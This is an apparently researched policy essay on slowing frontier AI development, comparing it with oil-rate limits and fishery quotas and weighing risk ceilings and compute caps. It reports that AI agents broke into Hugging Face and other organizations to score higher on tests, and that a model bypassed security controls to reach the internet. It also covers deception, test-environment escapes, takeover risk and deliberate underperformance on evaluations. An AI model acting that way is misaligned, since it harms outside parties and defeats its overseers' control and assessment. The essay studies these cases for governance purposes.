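Break-ins by the developers' own models were the more immediate cause of the pauses that followed. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release and says the company held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests. Its *Improving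 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Both companies gave up development time, but each was dealing with its own failures, and neither had promised to wait for the other. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that summer to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down, but noted that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

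An earlier paper, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, suggested that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when one model fails. This would keep the company whose model failed from falling behind, but its rivals would have to stop work because of another company's model.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorized internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause had evidently ended at least partly by late November, when thezvi's *AI #196* noted the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With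 A Press Office* (2026).

### Promises to slow the whole field

On September 12 Amodei called for restraint across the industry, not only at companies with a security problem. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was needed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He believed that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

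He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety and speed, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the proposal on evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported pacing, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But thezvi reports that the labs have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The essay won support and partly improved transparency, but it did not commit rivals to a slower pace.

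The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits, followed on September 29. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could sign it without delaying any models. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the companies would slow down together.

On November 30 Anthropic went further on its own and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

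Freedom Bunker reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The lost time probably matters, but less than it sounds. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock listing 11 days earlier, so it could afford to wait.

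Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. This comes closest to restraint meant to slow the race, because it delays the use of AI to speed up its own development. However, Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He does not think self-regulation is enough and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

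OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's that day. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. It was too early to tell whether rivals would eventually match Anthropic's delay.

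The restraint of 2026 had not visibly slowed the field by late November. On November 20, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that capabilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Progress might have been faster without the pauses, but a limited effect would fit Gan's model, in which one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule.

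### How far does the Yates comparison hold?

The firms in the Yates oil field could count one another's wells, and their umpire could check the output. But an AI company can train a model for months without its rivals knowing how capable it is. OpenAI says it cannot tell whether other labs follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could do some of the umpire's work, but only if every leading developer admits them and gives them enough access.

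There may also be too many competitors for a voluntary agreement to hold. Five American AI developers signed the White House accord, and private oil agreements began to fail at about five equal-sized firms. An agreement among those five developers would still leave out Chinese companies. New developers need enormous amounts of computing power, which helps keep the group small, but they can learn from existing models, so the group may still grow.

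Foreign competition may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. If American labs held back their new models for longer, Chinese labs would have less to learn from. An oil producer who stopped pumping had no similar way to slow his neighbours. A limit on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

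This argument applies to American labs slowing down together. An American lab that slows down alone can still lose customers and staff to the others, whose models are nearly as good. The labs are few enough that an agreement is possible, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Yates oil firms similarly turned to the state of Texas because they feared the antitrust laws.

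## How much extraction is safe, and is there an equivalent limit for AI?

A government that wants to slow a race has to choose a numerical limit to enforce. Oil regulators could use the maximum efficient rate, which is the fastest a reservoir can produce oil without reducing the total recovered. Fisheries regulators could use the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. Estimates of both were often wrong, but regulators could correct them by monitoring the field or the fish. The closest proposal for AI would cap each company's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe, and it would rely on expert judgement about an event that has never happened.

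### The fastest safe rate for an oil field

In some reservoirs, water beneath the oil pushes it up toward the wells. The water rises evenly if the owners produce slowly. If they produce too fast, it cannot fill the space left by the oil in time. Pressure then falls, gas comes out of the oil, and water breaks through to the wells along the easiest paths, leaving pockets of oil behind.

Engineers look for the rate at which this damage begins. Suppose a field's pressure holds steady when it produces 6,000 or 8,000 barrels a day, and each barrel brings up about 500 cubic feet of gas. At 10,000 barrels a day, the pressure starts to drop and the gas per barrel doubles. The engineers would put the maximum efficient rate near 8,000 barrels a day.

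Regulators still use the concept. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *May the Regional Supervisor limit my well or reservoir production rates?*, the official who oversees offshore drilling in a region may set a maximum efficient rate for a reservoir if producing too fast could reduce the total recovered. The official considers well tests, equipment limits, and how much gas and water come up with the oil. Texas decides such cases one at a time. For example, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Oil and Gas Proposals For Decision and Orders* lists an application by Delta Exploration for a single well on its Peeler lease.

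California had a weaker version under the California Code. A committee of producers or a state supervisor could recommend rates for a pool, but producers had no duty to follow them. The code did make it legal for producers to agree to follow the supervisor's recommendations, a protection the firms on the Yates field had lacked when they worried about the antitrust laws.

A market-demand quota depends instead on how much oil refiners want. If they want only 5,000 barrels a day from the field in the example, the quota falls to 5,000, although the reservoir could safely produce 8,000. If they want 15,000, the quota no longer protects the reservoir, whose maximum efficient rate is still 8,000. Market-demand quotas also needed protection from foreign oil. A former oil-company planner recalls in World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities* that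 in the 1960s the federal government restricted imports with monthly tickets for each refinery. By contrast, owners who keep to an efficient rate get more oil from their own field whatever foreign producers do.

The maximum efficient rate depends on costs as well as physics. The federal definition, which IADC Lexicon's *Maximum efficient rate (MER)* reproduces, requires a rate that allows "economic development" of the reservoir. Even with a limit on the whole reservoir, its owners can still race for bigger shares.

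### Maximum sustainable yield

A fish stock differs from an oil field because it can replace what people take. In 1954 the American biologist M. B. Schaefer described this with a simple equation:

yearly growth = *rB*(1 − *B* ÷ *K*).

Here *B* is the weight of the stock and *K* is its weight when nobody fishes it. The rate *r* is how fast the stock would grow if it were small and had plenty of food.

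A small stock grows little because it has few fish to breed. A stock near its natural maximum also grows little. Zuboy and Jones (1980), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About MSY and OY*, explain that crowded fish reproduce less efficiently and use more of their limited food just to stay alive. An unfished stock also has more old fish, which turn less of their food into new flesh. Growth is therefore highest in between, reaching *rK* ÷ 4 when the stock is at half of *K*.

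If a fish stock's growth rate *r* is 0.4 a year and its carrying capacity *K* is 100,000 tonnes, the maximum sustainable yield is 10,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 50,000 tonnes. At either 90,000 or 10,000 tonnes, the stock grows by only 3,600 tonnes a year.

### What a small overestimate can do

Suppose scientists estimate the unfished stock at 120,000 tonnes when it is really 100,000. They calculate a maximum sustainable yield of 12,000 tonnes, and regulators make that a fixed yearly quota. The real stock can never grow by more than 10,000 tonnes a year, so it shrinks by at least 2,000 tonnes every year until no fish are left.

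| Year | Stock (tonnes) | Growth during the year (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| **5** | 66,500 | 8,900 | 12,000 |
| **10** | 53,800 | 9,900 | 12,000 |
| **15** | 43,700 | 9,800 | 12,000 |
| **20** | 31,000 | 8,600 | 12,000 |
| **25** | 5,400 | 2,100 | 12,000 |
| **26** | 0 | – | – |

The decline would worry nobody for years, because fishing a stock down to about half its natural size is planned. After seven years the stock is near 60,000 tonnes, where scientists expected it to settle. Over the next decade it loses only about 2,000 tonnes a year, which survey errors could hide. The last 31,000 tonnes then disappear in six years. A real stock might collapse sooner. *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused* (Pauly and Froese, 2020) describes a version of the model in which fish reproduce less successfully once the stock falls below a quarter of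 its unfished size.

Regulators can make the same mistake much less harmful by limiting the catch to a constant fraction of the stock, which is one of the two most common harvest strategies according to the National Academies. In the example, the best fraction is 20 percent a year. If scientists overestimate the stock by a fifth every year, the fleet takes 24 percent of the actual stock. The stock then settles at 40,000 tonnes and the annual catch at 9,600, which is 400 tonnes less than at the best fraction, and the fishery survives. Hilborn writes in *A quick explanation of overfished, fully fished, and overfishing* that fishing slightly too hard may reduce the yield of real fisheries very little. But limiting the catch to a fraction protects the fish only if scientists notice when the stock shrinks, and they didn't notice in time with northern cod.

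Regulators could also leave a margin for error. In the 1980s, New Zealand adopted a policy of allowing two-thirds of the calculated maximum catch, according to Longhurst's *Mismanagement of Marine Fisheries*. Two-thirds of the mistaken 12,000 tonnes is 8,000, and under that quota the stock in the example would settle at about 72,000 tonnes.

### Larkin's epitaph

Maximum sustainable yield became policy before scientists had properly tested it. Wilbert Chapman, who was in charge of fisheries at the U.S. State Department, published a bell-shaped curve of sustainable catches in 1949. Pauly and Froese call it a "rhetorical device" with no theory behind it. Chapman put the tuna off Latin America, which American boats wanted to catch, on the underfished side of the curve and Alaskan salmon, which Japan wanted, on the overfished side. Within weeks the United States had signed three treaties that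 made maximum sustainable yield the goal, five years before Schaefer's paper appeared. Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, argue that the State Department used the concept as a political tool because it feared that limits on fishing could lead to limits on the passage of ships.

In a 1976 keynote address, published as *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (Larkin, 1977), the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin argued for abandoning the concept. In a mock epitaph in verse, he criticized it for recommending catches that were too high and for not saying how to divide them. The second criticism applies to mackerel. The countries that fish it agreed on the total catch scientists advised for 2025, then set quotas that added up to well above that total.

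The number was also less reliable than it looked. Zuboy and Jones list seven main assumptions behind the model, among them a constant environment, and conclude that no fishery can meet them all. One common way of fitting the model produces the expected curve even from random numbers. Scientists estimated the yield of Puerto Rico's spiny lobsters from just two years of data, 1951 and 1976. They assumed the fishery had been in balance in both years and arrived at 516,000 pounds.

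Scientists can locate the peak of the curve reliably only with data from both sides of it. Zuboy and Jones therefore warn that the model predicts the maximum best after the fleet has exceeded it, when limits are usually harder to impose. The peak can also move. *Potential harvest of most fish stocks largely unrelated to abundance* (2013) describes stocks that switch between periods of high and low productivity, so a target from one period can be too cautious or too generous in the next.

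Choosing a different model can also make a stock look healthier. Some agencies adopted curves that peak when the stock is at 30 to 40 percent of its unfished size instead of 50. In the example, a stock of 40,000 tonnes is overfished by Schaefer's standard but could be acceptable by theirs. Pauly and Froese blame such changes, and the practice of treating separate populations as one, for the collapse of many groups of orange roughy, a deep-water fish. They think that Larkin's epitaph was premature and that the original model works well if scientists fit it with modern methods. They are persuasive about the later distortions, but better methods can't make up for missing data.

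Defenders of the concept also had a practical argument. Gulland and Boerema, in *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels*, note that it gave regulators target figures with an objective scientific basis, although the paper recommends other measures where the simple model fails. The same argument applies to oil, because a technical standard gives a judge something to compare a limit with, even when engineers disagree about the exact figure. A federal court threw out the first East Texas limits as disguised price control, while the Supreme Court accepted Oklahoma's as protection against waste.

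Broader goals were harder to turn into a number. From 1976, American law told regional councils to aim for an "optimum" yield that also reflected economic, social and ecological factors. Zuboy and Jones expected many councils simply to use the maximum sustainable yield, because it was so hard to agree on what was optimal.

### From target to limit

Fisheries law kept the concept and gradually made it stricter. Tsikliras and Froese (2019) report that the vast majority of regional fisheries bodies have adopted it. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement requires governments to keep the risk of exceeding their reference points very low. If they exceed one, they must act without delay to restore the stock.

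Pauly and Froese explain why most scientists now treat the maximum sustainable yield as a limit. Even if regulators successfully aimed for the stock size that produces it, natural variation would leave the stock below that size half the time. The EU's 2013 fisheries policy therefore aims to keep stocks above that size. Australia aims for the catch that earns the most profit, which usually requires a larger stock and fewer boats. In the United States, a 1996 reform stopped regulators from raising the permitted yield above the maximum for economic or social reasons, though they can still lower it for those reasons.

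### A monthly ceiling on the risk from AI

AI has no fish stock or reservoir pressure to measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the government require each frontier developer to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1 percent a month. The group considers this the best of its four options in principle but the hardest to carry out.

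The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to a company as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. They have to estimate future risk because nobody could correct the limit after an irreversible takeover by AI.

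Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4, 1 and 3 percent. If their weights are 40, 40 and 20 percent, the average is 1.16 percent and the company has to slow down or become safer. If the weights are 45, 45 and 10 percent, the average is 0.93 percent and it may carry on. The company is the same in both cases, so people would have reason to dispute the choice of assessors and weights.

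The 1 percent comes from the same invented example as the 18-month race and the 75 percent risk of catastrophe in Gan's model of competing labs. In that example, the ceiling would lower the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, that is a risk of roughly 1 percent each per month. The group would allow more in the most dangerous months, because the risk would probably be lower early on.

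A monthly ceiling on each company's risk does not cap the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent. Over 30 months, it would be about 60 percent.

A risk of 1 percent a month is extremely dangerous by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Yet it thinks that keeping AI risk to even 1 percent a month might be very hard, since AI could change faster than companies can make it safe.

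In return, a company could choose how to reduce its risk. It could withdraw a model that tried to pass its own goals on to its successor, or use less efficient but safer methods. It could also move ahead when it had strong evidence of safety. A fixed limit on computing power would not reward any of this.

The group acknowledges serious weaknesses. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A ceiling on near-term risk might not encourage long-term safety research. Existing assessments are also not designed for this purpose. For example, the METR report on risks at frontier developers does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

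### Can a ceiling fit within a deadline?

A strict ceiling could also require a very long delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion to his model of the race among labs, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise limits on both risk and delay. He again uses the AI Futures Project's example, and its estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Development may therefore take 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. His risk ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

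Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so companies would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17.2 months in total, which fits within 30 months.

But these figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If it provides less than 57 percent of what Gan assumes, the companies need more than 30 months even with all their computing power on safety, so no policy can keep both promises. If it provides at least 69 percent, one policy that works is for the companies to spend a year on safety alone and then follow their original development path a year late. This works because their computing power keeps growing, so the same research takes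 up a smaller share of it. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan cannot say whether any policy would work.

At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in Gan's scenario, but customers would get no AI services for 30 months. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, companies could meet the ceiling with a smaller loss by working only on safety for seven and a half months, giving up about 4 percent of the value of their services over five years.

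Gan also finds that his ceiling and deadline alone guarantee only that total risk stays below 77 percent, which is no better than racing. The risk under his policies is much lower because companies stay far below the ceiling for most of the period. He describes the scenario's numbers as judgements and assumes that assessors can measure risk accurately.

That last assumption matters a great deal. In the fishing example, an overestimate of one-fifth was enough to destroy the stock. Suppose assessors think a company has cut the danger 57-fold, just enough to meet the ceiling, but its research was only 80 percent as productive as they believed. The actual cut is about 25-fold, and the company's risk is 2.2 times the permitted level. A regulator could discover the fishing error by counting the fish, but would have to rely on judgment to estimate the company's true risk.

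### Limits without a track record

| | Maximum efficient rate | Maximum sustainable yield | AI risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence for the limit** | Well tests and production records | Years of catches and surveys | Expert forecasts |
| **Evidence of compliance** | Barrels produced | Tonnes landed | Expert forecasts |
| **Warning that the limit is too loose** | Falling pressure, more gas or water | Fewer fish in surveys and nets | Perhaps smaller failures |
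| **Result of a modest error** | Some oil left underground | Smaller catches, or collapse if nobody responds | Perhaps an irreversible disaster |

Fisheries scientists argued about how many tonnes were safe to catch, but an inspector could still weigh a catch and check it against the limit. Under a ceiling on AI risk, a company that disputed the assessors' forecast would be disputing both whether the limit was reasonable and whether the company had exceeded it, and a court would have little evidence besides other experts' opinions.

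A period without disaster would also be weak evidence that companies were keeping to the permitted risk, and they could easily mistake luck for safety. If three companies each ran the permitted 1 percent risk every month, they would have about a 70 percent chance of getting through a year safely. If each ran a 3 percent risk, the chance would still be about 33 percent. A safe year would therefore be only about twice as likely at the permitted risk as at triple that risk.

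Smaller failures could give some warning, much as rising gas does in an oil field. Assessors could count how often models break out of their test environments or deceive their developers. But petroleum engineers had seen what happened to other fields after the gas rose, whereas nobody has seen how often such failures lead to a takeover, so expert estimates differ. The AI Futures Project's estimate is 75 percent, while Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers are lower still. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, it would average about 0.2 percent a month for each of three companies, and a 1 percent ceiling would slow them down only near the end, if at all.

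The history of fishing still offers some support for using an imperfect number. Regulators turned a disputed estimate of sustainable yield into a quota in tonnes, which they could enforce and later revise. A government could similarly use assessors' judgements about AI to choose how strict to be, then set the limit on something inspectors can measure, such as the share of computing power spent on developing new models. Experts would still disagree about where to set the limit, but the government could enforce it before they agreed on the probability of a catastrophe.

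## Can AI development be measured well enough to ration it?

Regulators could measure AI development well enough to enforce rough limits on companies whose data centres they know about, as long as auditors can work inside those companies. But every unit they might use is a worse measure than a barrel of oil or a tonne of fish. A chip's operations leave no physical product to weigh, and each year developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Official statistics missed about a third of the world's fish catch, even though fish are much easier to count.

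### How well do governments count fish?

The only worldwide record of fish catches comes from figures that governments send to the Food and Agriculture Organization, a United Nations agency. In *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, Pauly and Zeller (2016) estimated the catch from every kind of fishing between 1950 and 2010. They started from the official figures and added estimates of unreported catches, using evidence such as the number of boats, a typical boat's catch and the amount of seafood people ate. Their total was about 50 percent higher than the official one. For the peak year, 1996, they estimated 130 million tonnes, compared with the official figure of 86 million.

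Much of the missing catch was legal. Governments often left out fish that families caught to eat or that people caught for sport. The official record also excludes fish that crews throw overboard, about 10 million tonnes a year between 2000 and 2010. Pauly and Zeller acknowledge that many of their national estimates are very uncertain. But the gaps mattered because they hid much of a decline. After 1996 the official catch fell by 0.38 million tonnes a year, which the agency cautiously called stability, while the reconstructed catch fell by 1.22 million. Governments had begun to count more small-scale fishing, which partly masked the fall in industrial catches.

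Deliberate fraud can be very hard to detect. In Scotland, skippers and three processing plants got 170,000 tonnes of mackerel and herring, worth around £63 million, past the European quota system, according to Shetland News' *A black day for fishing* (2012). While a boat was still at sea, the skipper and the factory agreed by phone how much of the catch to declare, and the skipper's logbook, his landing declaration and the factory's sales note all gave the same false figure. At the Shetland Catch factory, rigged scales showed inspectors a false weight and sent the true one to a computer in the loft.

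The payments still had to cover the real catch. One method was to inflate the recorded price, so a factory that bought 1,000 tonnes at £370 a tonne could record 500 tonnes at £740. Inspectors had long suspected fraud, but they made the connection only after hiring the accounting firm KPMG, which found that two of the firms had earned more than their declared landings could explain. In February 2012, up to ten years after the landings, a court fined 17 skippers and one processing firm a total of £720,000 (Hall, 2012, *Caught! Scottish skippers fined £720,000 over fishing fraud*). The three sets of false records had matched because the people who wrote them were working together.

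Records are more reliable when outsiders keep them. Trawlers that catch bottom-dwelling fish off British Columbia have had full observer coverage at sea since 1996, with further checks at the dock, according to *Ethical reflections on the COVID-19 pandemic in the global seafood industry*. *Characterizing preferences of fishermen to inform decision-making* reports that illegal catches are very low in Alaska's closely monitored halibut fishery. Such thorough coverage is unusual. Observers often cover less than 20 percent of fishing activity, according to *Observer coverage and interaction rates determine the choice*.

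Partial observer coverage can still show how unreliable crews' own records are. *Patterns of Dolphin Bycatch in a North-Western Australian Trawl Fishery* found that observers recorded accidental dolphin catches at more than twice the rate that skippers logged. *Knowing the fishery to know the bycatch* points out that crews tend to change how they fish when they know someone is watching, so the true gap may be wider.

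Satellites help monitor fishing, but they miss a lot. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma et al., 2024) matched radar images with ships' broadcast positions and found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many of these vessels may have been fishing legally, because not every country requires the broadcasts and some governments keep their tracking data private. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle et al., 2022) estimates that crews hide up to 6 percent of vessel activity by switching off their transmitters.

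Governments are still closing these gaps. EU rules that took effect in January 2024 require tracking devices on fishing boats, and electronic monitoring on larger ones to stop crews from dumping fish. But governments can exempt some boats under 9 metres from tracking until the end of 2029, according to the European Parliament's *Fisheries control*.

Despite these problems, fish and oil have three properties that make them suitable for quotas. They are physical, so an inspector can weigh a catch or measure the oil in a tank. They usually pass through a limited number of ports, factories, pipelines or refineries before reaching customers, which is why controls on transport helped stop hot oil. And one tonne of a given species is much like another, so regulators can add up catches. AI computing power has the first two properties to some extent, because it depends on physical chips from a few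 factories. It lacks the third, because an hour on the same chip might be spent answering customers' questions or testing an idea that makes every later model cheaper to train.

### What could a regulator count instead?

Governments already use training compute in AI law. Besides its monthly risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project suggested three other measures the U.S. government could use to slow AI development. It had worked on them for less than a week and called them tentative.

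| Unit | Suggested number | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | 10²⁵ operations brings extra duties in the EU | Cloud companies and auditors | The same compute buys more capability each year |
| **Shares of compute** | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside the company | Total compute keeps growing, and safety work can improve capability |
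| **Age of models used in AI research** | At least 9 months | Auditors with access to training records and usage logs | Companies can improve an old model |
| **Capability score** | None given | Outside testers | Tests become too easy, and companies can hide capability |

### Training compute and the shrinking cap

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may exceed it, but they then have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. A government that wanted to ration AI could use the same measure to set a cap.

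Large training runs are fairly easy to see. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

The capability that a given amount of compute can produce is much less stable. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency triples every year, 10²⁶ FLOP can achieve after three years what required 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Barnett cites estimates of this growth ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match what a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP allows later.

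| Efficiency growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3-fold** | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| **10-fold** | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| **60-fold** | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 × 10³¹ |

The cap allows ten times the original limit after about 25 months at the lowest estimate and after less than seven months at the highest.

A regulator could lower the cap every year, as fisheries regulators adjust the total catch, but it would have to know by how much. If it cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year while efficiency actually grew 60-fold a year, the cap would be 20 times too loose after one year and 400 times too loose after two. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research that improves efficiency. Those restrictions would be much harder to check than limits on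 training runs, because a researcher can have a good idea without using any chips.

Developers can also get around a cap without waiting for better methods. They can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a particular task. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or let a model work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer compensates by using more compute to run the model. These figures are illustrative, but the paper finds that none of the existing thresholds it reviews counts the compute used to run models.

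*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training compute and running compute, each with its own weight. With equal weights, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ to answer a question would score 26 + 15 = 41. A model that takes 10²⁴ to train and 10¹⁷ to answer would get the same score. The paper calls this measure imperfect. Another difficulty is that users can run a model for longer after a regulator has approved it, which could raise its score without further training.

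### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's rule on compute shares would let companies train models of any size but limit the share of their compute they could use to make AI more capable. At least 70 percent would go to running models for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would amount to a pause.

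These minimums would require large changes. Gan reports that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute, and that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Spending differs somewhat from use, but reaching 70 percent would probably mean roughly doubling the customers' share. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so it might find enough customers.

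Auditors with the same access as employees would check the shares. They would also need to make sure work for customers did not feed back into research. For example, an outside firm could use a company's model to produce training data and sell it back to the company. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The Scottish fraud suggests that auditors should also check a company's reported compute use against its revenue. If a company claims that 70 percent of its compute serves customers but its revenue accounts for only 40 percent, auditors should ask how it used the other 30 percent. Inflated prices could hide the gap, as in Scotland, so auditors would need to compare prices too. Free services would also complicate the calculation.

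Safety research is the hardest part to audit because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would avoid separating the two by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay for all of that research but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The group suggests first requiring companies to spend at least about 5 percent of their compute on safety, a share small enough to do little harm if they spent it all on capability, and raising the minimum to 25 percent once the arrangement works. Even then, the group assumes in its projections that published safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

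Limits on the share of compute used for research also lose their effect as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses half of them for capability research. A 5 percent limit cuts that from 50,000 chips to 5,000. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the permitted 5 percent equals 50,000 of the original chips after about 20 months. Gan also assumes that cutting compute slows research less than proportionately. In his model, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens an 18-month race by only about four months.

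The AI Futures Project also worries that most of the extra time from a constant share would come while models are still relatively weak. It thinks extra time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

The group's model-age rule would delay progress more at those later stages. Companies could build and sell new models but would have to wait perhaps nine months after training finished before using them in AI research. That is far longer than Anthropic's 14 days or the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law.

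The rule would slow development more when progress is faster. If models become twice as productive at research every three months, the newest model is eight times as productive as one from nine months ago. If doubling takes a year, the newest model is only about 1.7 times as productive. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule without giving up much, since they would expect it to slow development only slightly.

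A date is easier to check than a compute share, but companies would dispute which date counts. A company could fine-tune a nine-month-old model with last week's methods, give it better tools or let it work longer on each problem. If fine-tuning reset the model's age to zero, the company could not correct a dangerous flaw without waiting another nine months to use the model for research. If it didn't, the company could keep improving the model while it still counted as old.

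Auditors would also have to decide what counts as helping with AI research. A model that designs a training method clearly helps, but one that fixes a software error might be working on either a research project or a billing system. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. It considers the rule competitive with its other proposals but says it has evaluated the rule in less depth.

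### Why capability scores are poor legal units

A government could also measure capability directly. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like it to decide when to tighten compute shares. A law could instead bar the use of models above a certain score for AI research, although the AI Futures Project considers this more complicated than an age rule.

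Capability tests would come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they stop working when models become too good for them. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. A legal limit of 10 hours might therefore be enforceable, but a limit of 40 hours would be beyond what the test can reliably measure.

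Results also depend more on luck when a test has few tasks. Suppose a law bans any model that solves more than half of a set of ten very long tasks. A model that would solve 60 percent of such tasks in the long run has about a 37 percent chance of solving five or fewer and being allowed. A model that would solve 40 percent has about a 17 percent chance of solving six or more and being banned. More tasks would reduce both errors, but long tasks are expensive to write, and testers have to keep them secret so that developers can't train on them.

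Whoever maintains an index of AI capability must keep replacing easy tests with harder ones, and each replacement can change how models compare. A fisheries inspector can recalibrate a scale against a known weight, but AI testers have no fixed unit of intelligence to calibrate against. A company whose model scores just above a legal limit could therefore reasonably argue that a different mix of tests would have put it below.

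Companies would also have a reason to make their models do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by fine-tuning a model on research tasks to see whether its performance jumps, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Both checks require deep access to the company, as the compute shares do.

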